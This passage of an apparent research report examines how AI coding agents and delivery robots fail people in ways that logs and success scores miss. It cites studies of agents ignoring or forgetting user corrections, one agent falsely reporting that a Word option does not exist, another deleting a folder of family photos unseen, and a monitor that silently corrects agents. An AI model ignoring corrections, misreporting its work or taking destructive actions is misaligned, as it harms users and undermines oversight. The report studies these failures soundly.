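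In 90.50% of incidents, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to undo, and 11 of the 16,118 incidents caused damage that was hard to undo. A test that checks only the final code would miss most of this harm.

### Failures that draw no objection

Tang and colleagues have no data on mistakes that developers quietly fix, don't notice, or decide aren't worth complaining about. They expect some kinds of mistakes to be undercounted more than others, because people are more likely to complain about a broken rule than about a small bug they can fix themselves. Suppose an agent breaks 100 rules and writes 100 small bugs, and developers object to 80 of the broken rules and 20 of the bugs. Broken rules will make up 80% of the recorded incidents, even though the two problems are equally common.

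Takeover is especially easy to miss. A developer who was looking forward to designing a feature may say nothing when the agent delivers it finished, because the code works and there is nothing to correct.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how many failures pass without a reaction. They had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found a failure in 62,557 of them, and in 79% of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem. But 63% of all the conversations contained only one user message, so those users never had the chance to object in writing. In longer conversations, 50% of failures drew no reaction.

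Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. The newer models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. This second result is weak evidence because each conversation ended after one reply, so no user could react. The share of failures that are invisible may also be different for coding agents, since developers can run the code and see whether it works.

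A record of the code that developers kept can reveal some silent corrections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) links coding sessions to the changes that developers later saved to their projects. In the September 2026 version of the data, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in those changes. Agents rewrote some of the rest, and developers changed or discarded the remainder. Discarded code isn't always a failure, because some of it may have been useful only for finding a bug.

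### How a successful session can be full of corrections

SWE-chat contains sessions from developers who installed a logging tool and agreed to publish the logs. The first release, in April 2026, had about 6,000 sessions, and the September version has more than three times as many. Tang and colleagues' data includes 5,785 SWE-chat sessions, so the two studies are not independent.

A language model rated the success of each session from 0 to 100. In the September version, 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50, compared with 90% in an earlier version. Yet in sessions with the agent Claude Code, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% when interruptions of the agent are included. In the first release, pushback was 39% and interruptions were 5%.

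These results are compatible because the rating depends mainly on whether the agent fulfilled the requests and how the session ended. Under the rating instructions, a session can score between 50 and 69 even if the user had to repeat a correction, so a session with an ignored correction can count towards the 87.5%. As in the robot-arm trials, the score is higher because the person repairs the agent's mistakes.

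The two figures are also percentages of different things, sessions and prompts. Suppose nine developers each have a smooth session with two prompts, and a tenth needs 60 prompts and pushes back after 36 of them. Then 90% of the sessions went smoothly, but users pushed back after 36 of 78 prompts, or 46%. Real sessions vary this much in length. In Tang and colleagues' data, the median command-line session had five user messages, and one in twenty had 59 or more.

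Some pushback doesn't mean the agent failed. Baumann and colleagues count a message as a correction if the user supplies missing information or changes the requirements, for example with "on second thought, skip the tests". Kim and colleagues built simulated users from recorded sessions, and in their user study they excluded information that the agent could not have had. But changes of mind probably explain only a small part of the pushback. In the first release of SWE-chat, users who changed their overall goal were the dominant type in only 5% to 10% of sessions. Far more users kept the same goal and corrected how the agent pursued it.

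Both figures are also uncertain. The model that labelled pushback gave the right yes-or-no answer for 79 of 100 test messages. If all of its errors went in the same direction, the true rate could be as low as about 25% or as high as about 67%, although the errors probably partly cancel out. The success ratings are probably too high, because users who abandon an agent's work often don't save the session log.

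In one session with a score of 10, the agent kept changing the wrong setting of an animation despite the user's corrections. In another, the user asked the agent to update a project's introductory file, but it started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

Many interruptions come just as the agent is about to act. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent had just finished planning, although this step makes up only 0.1% of all its actions. These users apparently wanted to decide for themselves how to proceed. Claude Code asked them a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

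### Corrections from an automatic monitor

Some corrections can be automated. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built at Meta that regularly checks a coding agent's recent steps. If the monitor detects a problem, it adds an instruction, hidden from the user, to the agent's conversation. In one case, a developer had asked the agent to use a particular code-review tool, but the agent began reading the code itself. After the monitor's reminder, the agent used the tool.

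Nanda and colleagues had a language model examine the 15 steps after each intervention in 10,554 runs. It counted the agent as recovered if the problem had stopped and the agent was making progress. Agents recovered in 90.9% of runs with one intervention and 79.1% of runs with several.

Four members of the team then hand-coded a random selection of these runs to find out why agents had or had not recovered. They agreed on a list of categories, labelled the runs independently and reconciled their results. These are the reasons for non-recovery:

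| Reason | Share of runs without recovery |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored the correction | 37% |
| The agent stopped too early | 22% |
| A tool or the code editor failed | 19% |
| Conflicting code changes were hard to combine | 11% |
| The agent misjudged its own state | 11% |

Ignored corrections were the largest group, at 37% of runs without recovery. Those runs made up about 15% of the 10,554 with an intervention, so if the hand-coded selection was representative, agents ignored the correction in roughly 6% of all runs with an intervention. Nanda and colleagues don't report how many runs they coded or how often the four coders agreed.

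The recovery rates don't show how much the monitor helped, because some agents would have recovered anyway. Sometimes an agent had already solved the problem before a delayed correction arrived. A separate comparison gives a better idea of the effect: the monitor detected problems in 18.6% of its checks when it only watched and in 15.1% when it also intervened. This improvement is useful but much smaller than a 90% recovery rate might suggest.

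This is also only indirect evidence about how agents respond to people. The monitor can be wrong, and an agent that ignores a mistaken correction may be doing what the user wants. A person can explain an objection, repeat it or stop the agent. The users in these runs didn't know the monitor had corrected the agent, so they couldn't support or withdraw the correction.

### When the user cannot see the screen

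A user has to notice a mistake before they can correct it. In *Are We There Yet?* (September 2026), Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues had eight blind people use an agent that operates Windows programs. Over three weeks, the participants gave it 1,258 commands, such as inserting a table or changing a font. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of the commands and parts of another 34.3%.

Kodandaram and colleagues write that many failures occurred when agents carried on instead of pausing, asking for clarification or adapting to corrections. They don't count these failures as a group, but they do count some related ones. In 20.6% of the 431 partly completed commands, the agent dropped one of the user's requirements, for example by changing the font but not its size. In 17.6%, it failed to recognise when to stop, as when an agent asked to create a spreadsheet page kept adding more.

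Sighted users could notice many of these mistakes at a glance. One participant wanted a page number centred at the bottom, but an agent put it on the right. A screen reader user, who hears the screen read aloud item by item, would have to find the page number and check its alignment. The agent gave audio feedback after each action, but someone who hears that a task is complete may have no reason to check the details.

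The agent's report can also be false. In one case, the agent failed to find Word's settings for custom margins and reported that there was no matching option. A participant who believed this would have given up on a task that was possible. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this problem limited verifiability, meaning that users often have no independent way to check what an agent tells them. The harm can be serious if the agent has misread a medicine label or wrongly described a street crossing as clear.

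Counting objections would therefore probably underestimate failures most for people who can't easily check the agent's work. But the study had no sighted comparison group and did not measure how many mistakes participants missed, so the size of this effect is unknown. Participants also avoided sensitive tasks such as banking, and some stopped giving the agent certain kinds of work after repeated failures, but these decisions don't appear in the record as failed commands.

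Several participants wanted help without giving up control. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Another didn't always want the agent to do the whole task. A question before an important step would also let them correct the agent while its mistake was still easy to undo.

Sighted people have the same problem when an agent works out of view. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Cowork to clean up a computer desktop. The user couldn't see which files the agent was removing, so they had no chance to correct it before a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared.

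### Not understood, forgotten or not followed

Suppose a developer tells an agent to leave the old settings file alone, and the agent edits it again. It may have taken "old" to mean a different file, lost track of the instruction, or described the instruction correctly and edited the file anyway. (An agent may also have a good reason to continue if the correction is probably wrong, as in the off-switch calculations and the tests with mistaken code edits.)

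| Kind of ignored correction | Typical sign | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Not understood | The agent restates the correction wrongly or changes the wrong thing | A more specific correction |
| Forgotten | The agent follows the correction at first and breaks it later | A reminder just before the relevant step |
| Understood but not followed | The agent restates the correction accurately and then breaks it | A check that blocks the action or demands a revision |

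"Understood" here means only that the agent can restate the correction accurately and say what it applies to.

Vague corrections are easier to misunderstand. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares feedback that gives the right answer, feedback that only identifies the problem, and a bare "Wrong." Models fixed the mistake less often when the feedback was less specific. Some of these failures may not be misunderstandings, since a model can understand "Wrong." and still not know the right answer.

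To test for forgetting, researchers can remind the agent of the correction. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, found 142 cases in long coding sessions where an agent had violated a user's correction. From these they built 19 new tasks that did not mention the users' preferences, then checked whether six models followed them:

| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
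| No past corrections | 31.6% |
| Corrections retrieved by a memory program | 42.5% |
| A full list of rules from past corrections | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, plus checks during the work | 70.1% |

Without any past corrections, the agents violated 68.4% of the preferences. Giving them the full list of corrections reduced this to 45%, so not having the corrections explains only about a third of the violations. In the remaining cases, the agents were given the correction and still violated it. Some acknowledged it or repeated it in their plan first. Others treated it as less important than finishing the task.

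The checks prevented more violations, perhaps because they caught agents that had lost track of a rule during a long task. They may also have made agents follow rules that the agents would otherwise have given low priority. Zhou and colleagues chose the tasks from cases where agents had already gone wrong, so these percentages don't show how often agents ignore corrections in everyday use.

In a second experiment, simulated users corrected agents during one set of tasks, and the agents then worked on new tasks without further corrections. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna violated 99.8% of the preference checks without memory of the corrections and 34.7% with Zhou and colleagues' method. Its average task scores were almost identical, at 77.4 and 77.2.

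Some agents may repeat a mistake because it is in their record. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small language models right after a failed command and its error message. The models repeated the command exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failed attempt. Most of the effect came from having the command in the text, whatever message followed it. The feedback came from a program, but a user's correction might have the same problem if the agent's mistake stays in the conversation.

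Tang and colleagues' cause labels roughly match the three kinds of ignored correction. They attributed 15.36% of incidents to an unclear instruction, 4.30% to lost context and 36.49% to a failure to follow a clear instruction. They could not determine the cause of another 26.85% from the record. But these labels cover all the incidents, including those where the agent ignored no correction. The label for failing to follow a clear instruction also includes cases with no more specific explanation, and "lost context" applies whether or not the agent really forgot.

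An evaluator could learn more by copying a session up to just before the agent repeats its mistake, then continuing the copies in three ways. One set continues unchanged, another includes a reminder of the correction, and in the third the evaluator asks the agent to restate the correction. If the agent edits the old settings file in 12 of 20 unchanged copies but only 2 of 20 with the reminder, it had probably lost track of the instruction. If the reminder makes no difference and the agent restates the instruction accurately, it understood the instruction but did not follow it. The evaluator should keep the last two sets separate because restating a correction is itself a reminder.

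## Obstruction by robots in hospitals, streets and homes

When someone steps aside for a robot in a hospital corridor, there is usually no record of it, and the robot's log shows a completed delivery. A developer's objection to a coding agent's edit, by contrast, stays in the session log. To study obstruction by robots, researchers have to watch the corridor and talk to the people who use it.

Delivery robots receive their destination with the order, so they don't have to infer anyone's goal. But they work among people with goals of their own. The robot helps some of these people, such as a nurse waiting for medicine. Others are bystanders, who may have to wait for the robot or walk around it.

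### The same robot on two kinds of ward

*Robots in Organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) reports fieldwork at a hospital where a robot called TUG made deliveries to the wards. TUG navigates corridors and lifts on its own and announces its arrival. Staff on post-partum units made it part of their routine, while staff on medical units resisted it.

Two interviewees' opinions of a robot colleague differed so much that an average would describe neither person. One, a post-natal worker quoted in Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, called the robot "a delight". The other, quoted in Mind Hacks' *On the soul of robots* (2009), complained of standing aside for patients while the robot "just barrels right on".

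The medical units had more emergencies and patient transports, and their staff had little tolerance for interruptions. The review *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* reports that objects left in the corridors led to collisions between the robot and staff, patients or visitors. Some staff abused the robot physically and verbally. Boinot adds in *A robot as a co-worker?* that the post-natal unit had a maintenance worker who didn't have to transport patients and was always there to load the linen. Without such a person, someone has to interrupt other work each time the robot arrives.

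The wards differed in all these ways at once, so the study can't show which difference mattered most. But staff on both kinds of ward objected when the robot stopped in a corridor for several minutes, because it could block the way in an emergency. A delivery record would show such a stop as a late arrival at most. If no emergency happened during the stop, the record would be accurate, but it would leave out the risk that worried the nurses.

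### Kitchen staff who got help and porters who didn't

In 2016, a medium-sized Danish hospital installed mobile robots to help its kitchen staff by pulling heavy carts of cutlery through the basement. Porters who drove trucks through the same narrow hallways got no benefit from the robots.

For *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021) interviewed 26 employees, 16 of them kitchen staff, and watched two robots at work. The hospital had marked robot lanes at the hallway junctions, but the robots left them to avoid trucks, cyclists, pedestrians and boxes on the floor. They drove slowly, often in the middle of the hallway where nobody could get past, and stopped when their sensors detected something too close. A robot blocked by a box that nobody moved could stand there until its battery ran down.

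Some porters retaliated by switching robots off, locking them in rooms or pouring food into them. The kitchen staff then had to deal with missing carts, and 8 of the 16 did some of the robots' work themselves because they couldn't rely on the robots. A tablet showed the staff where a robot was, but not what it was doing or whether a person had caused the problem.

Delivery records from the Danish basement would have shown a problem, but it would have looked like a technical fault. An evaluator who interviewed only the kitchen staff might also have concluded that the fault was technical. The simulated bystanders in Yang and colleagues' grids never retaliate, so their losses don't affect the user's reward. In the Danish basement, the porters' losses ended up harming the people the robots were supposed to help.

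### What a count of deliveries leaves out

A much larger trial at an American hospital collected both logs and observations. ChristianaCare's *Charting Nurse-led Innovation* reports that the hospital's robots made more than 48,600 deliveries between April 2022 and August 2025, travelling 8,300 miles in 32,100 hours of operation. They averaged about a quarter of a mile per hour, so they must have stood still for most of that time. The totals don't show whether they were at a charging station or in a doorway.

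Over seven weeks in 2022, a research team that included nurses observed 89 robot deliveries totalling 33 hours. The robots managed hallways well but had trouble with lifts, closed doors and moving obstacles, and often needed a human attendant. Staff also retraced the robots' routes on foot and compared the times. This revealed delays not visible in the digital logs, such as long pauses at doorways and repeated attempts to trigger a badge reader. The hospital then adjusted the doors.

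Even an on-time delivery could take up a nurse's time. The robots left medicine at a central point on the ward, and nurses reported having to search for it or phone the pharmacy. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) argues that hospitals shouldn't judge the benefit to staff by the number of trips alone, because a robot's trip doesn't necessarily free a continuous stretch of time that a nurse can spend on patients.

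Lifts are a particular problem because people can't walk around a robot inside one. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* reports on Moxi, a five-foot, 300-pound robot whose maker says it has completed over 1.3 million tasks. A nurse at Tacoma General Hospital said Moxi had once followed a colleague into a lift and wedged her into a corner. She had to ride to the robot's floor, wait for it to leave, and go back down. A count of completed lift rides would include this one as a success.

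This is a second-hand account from an anonymous nurse, and during contract negotiations nurses at another hospital in the group had resented the money spent on the robots. But the problem is old. Next Nature's *The Robot Versus the Sign* (2009) quotes a visitor to Stanford Hospital who described a delivery robot that spun around in a lift and nearly knocked her down. When she returned several years later, a sign told people not to board the lift with the robot. Such a sign prevents collisions by making people wait for the next lift, so the robot's record improves even though the robot hasn't changed.

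Tacoma General dropped the Moxi robot in August 2025 because staff rarely used it. Moxi's maker said the early deployments had helped it improve how the robot uses lifts. Five other hospitals told Proof News that they still run the programme.

### A wheelchair user in the road

Most people a robot meets on pavements are bystanders. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane street at the University of Pittsburgh. A Starship Technologies delivery robot stood motionless on the kerb ramp at the far side. *Lessons From My Standoff With an Autonomous Sidewalk Robot* (Ackerman, 2019) describes how the robot did not move as the walk signal was ending, and how Ackerman was still in the street when the traffic light turned green. She forced her wheelchair up the kerb beside the ramp, which caused a painful jolt and could have left her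 stuck halfway.

The robot had stopped at a crossing, blocking Ackerman's only safe way off the road. It would have been a minor nuisance to a pedestrian who could step over the kerb. Because stopping at a crossing is a normal part of a delivery, a log of deliveries and arrival times would probably show nothing unusual.

The university paused the robots less than two hours after she posted about the incident, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns*. Starship and the university talked to her the next day about what had gone wrong and changes to the robots' programming. The robots returned four days later with more human supervision. The Spoon reported that another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, said a Starship robot had blocked her on a pavement earlier that month.

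### Why a careful robot stops in the way

A robot can get stuck because it is trying to avoid a collision. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this in 2010 as the **freezing robot problem**. *Frozone* (2020) says it occurs when the robot's software calculates that every available speed and direction may lead to a collision. The robot then halts, or moves back and forth without getting anywhere.

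Suppose a robot 60 cm wide meets a person 50 cm wide in a corridor 2 metres wide. The robot has to stay 20 cm away from people and walls, so it needs a gap of 100 cm to pass. The person is walking down the middle, which leaves 75 cm on each side. If the robot treats the person as an obstacle that will keep moving straight ahead, it finds no safe path and stops. If it was also in the middle of the corridor, it is now in the person's way.

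Uncertainty makes this worse. If the robot predicts that the person might drift up to 60 cm to either side in the next few seconds, the space it has to avoid grows from 50 cm to 170 cm, and almost the whole corridor seems blocked. Better predictions can reduce this uncertainty, but *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) notes that even perfect predictions of each person's path don't solve the problem if the planner doesn't model how people and robots cooperate. In the corridor, the person only has to move 25 cm to one side to let the robot through, and most people would do so without thinking.

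A planner can allow for this by choosing a path for the robot and an expected path for the person together. In the example, their centres have to be 75 cm apart as they pass. If *r* is how far the robot moves to one side and *h* is how far the person moves to the other, a simple planner could solve

$$\min_{r,h}\; r^2+w\,h^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad r+h\ge 75$$

where *w* is how much the person's effort counts compared with the robot's. At *w* = 1, each moves 37.5 cm. At *w* = 2, the robot moves 50 cm, which is as far as the wall allows, and the person moves 25 cm.

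*Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) tested a planner that can propose cooperative solutions. In an empty corridor wide enough for two, the robot usually passed the person without a collision, and in the best runs the plan assigned more of the effort to the robot. But the robot did not use the option of pulling into an open room to let the person by. In a cluttered corridor, which was more like a real clinic, it avoided collisions but was "neither proactive nor anticipative enough".

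### When the other person can't give way

Planning for mutual yielding assumes that people can yield. In the corridor example, if the person can't move aside, *h* is 0 and there is no solution, so the robot has to back out. The same applies to a robot on a kerb ramp that a wheelchair user needs. Girma (2020), who walks with a guide dog, writes that she hoped a robot in her path would identify a pedestrian and roll away, but it "stayed put". A planner that waits for the person to do their share of the yielding would fail in the same way.

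*Frozone* is designed to make robots freeze less often in crowds of up to one person per square metre, without relying on people to cooperate. In denser crowds, according to the paper, freezing is hard to eliminate without their help.

When a person and a robot both try to yield, they can also choose the same side. On 13 September 2025, Mark Chaney-Gay was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood and tried to overtake a robot operated by Serve Robotics. In *West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision* (CBS News, 2025), he said that when he tried to go right, the robot followed him. He then tried to pass on the left, but it cut him off and braked, and they collided. He was not hurt, but said he would have fallen if he had been on his crutches.

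After examining the incident, Serve said that the system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then came to a full stop, which the company calls its fail-safe state. A record of delivery times would show this as a pause of a few moments. Chaney-Gay's video shows what happened during the pause and why stopping directly in front of someone isn't always safe.

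### Rules for robots on pavements

More than 20 US states treat delivery robots as pedestrians, according to Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*. Pennsylvania passed such a law in 2020, the year after Ackerman's encounter. The law requires drivers to yield to the robots at crossings, and the robots to give way to pedestrians and cyclists. A robot standing still on a kerb ramp can block people, so to comply there it would have to move out of their way.

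MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* reports that Toronto has banned delivery robots from pavements since 2021, San Francisco confines them to less busy areas, and Chicago has banned them from two small areas. Glendale, California, was considering a temporary ban while it worked out rules on accessibility, insurance and busy streets. A councillor there had seen a standoff between a robot and an elderly person. Starship says that its robots are safe and that sharing a pavement with one is a new experience for many people.

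People also obstruct robots. In October 2026, police in Philadelphia cited Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, for disorderly conduct after she refused to let a delivery robot pass. She told CNN that she had been blocking robots for months as a protest, usually for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. An operator's list of long stops would mix these protests with stops in which the robot was the obstacle. Tu's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* describes a third kind of stop, in which two robots in Miami blocked each other until one backed out.

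### Helpers that make the work slower

A robot can also delay the person it is supposed to help. Nurses at ChristianaCare often walked to a neighbouring ward to borrow supplies. To use a robot for this, one nurse had to phone another, who had to stop work, call the robot, wait for it, load it and send it off. The hospital estimated that a three-minute errand might take fifteen with the robot. Nurses therefore kept walking, and errands done without the robot don't count as slow deliveries.

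*PARTNR* (2024), a benchmark from Meta with 100,000 household tasks in 60 simulated houses, measures a similar effect. When real people worked with a helper based on a language model, the pair needed 1.5 times as many steps as two people working together and 1.1 times as many as one person alone.

Suppose a person needs 100 steps to tidy a room alone. With the helper, it takes about 110, and with another person about 73. Puig and colleagues' speedup measure puts the helper at −9% and the human partner at +36%.

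The step counts don't show whether the helper stood in doorways, moved the wrong objects, or did things the person had to redo. The helpers also used models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

### How common is it?

The incidents in Pittsburgh and West Hollywood show that these failures happen, but not how often. They became known because someone published an account or a video, and people rarely publish either when a robot passes without trouble.

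Complaint counts are a poor measure of how often robots obstruct people. Santa Monica has 50 to 100 delivery robots, and the official in charge told Tu that complaints about them are quite rare. Suppose 75 robots each pass 200 people a day, or 450,000 encounters a month in total. If one encounter in 1,000 forced somebody to stop or step into the road, there would be 450 such incidents a month. If one in 100 of those people complained, the city would receive four or five complaints.

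An overall rate could also hide who is affected. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs and a robot on a kerb ramp blocks all of them but nobody else, 99% of pedestrians still get past. The evaluator has to report results for wheelchair users separately, as with a helper that fails on only one goal. A forecast cited by Engadget puts the number of delivery robots worldwide at 559,000 by 2035, up from 28,000 in 2025.

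Hospital research has other gaps. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?* (Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 40 studies of hospital employees and robots. Many relied on interviews, questionnaires or earlier literature, and only about one in five listed observation as a method. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* points to a lack of evidence from experience that robots will make a meaningful difference to nursing.

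Each field study also describes only one site. Mutlu and Forlizzi found opposite reactions to the same robot within one hospital, so results from one building may not hold in another. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* warns against transferring results to another hospital unless its workflow and resources are comparable.

Operators could produce better figures using the cameras that many delivery robots already carry. They could sample footage at random and have reviewers count how often people stop, detour or step into the road, with separate counts for people who use wheelchairs, canes or guide dogs. The footage would still not show people who take a different route to avoid the robots.
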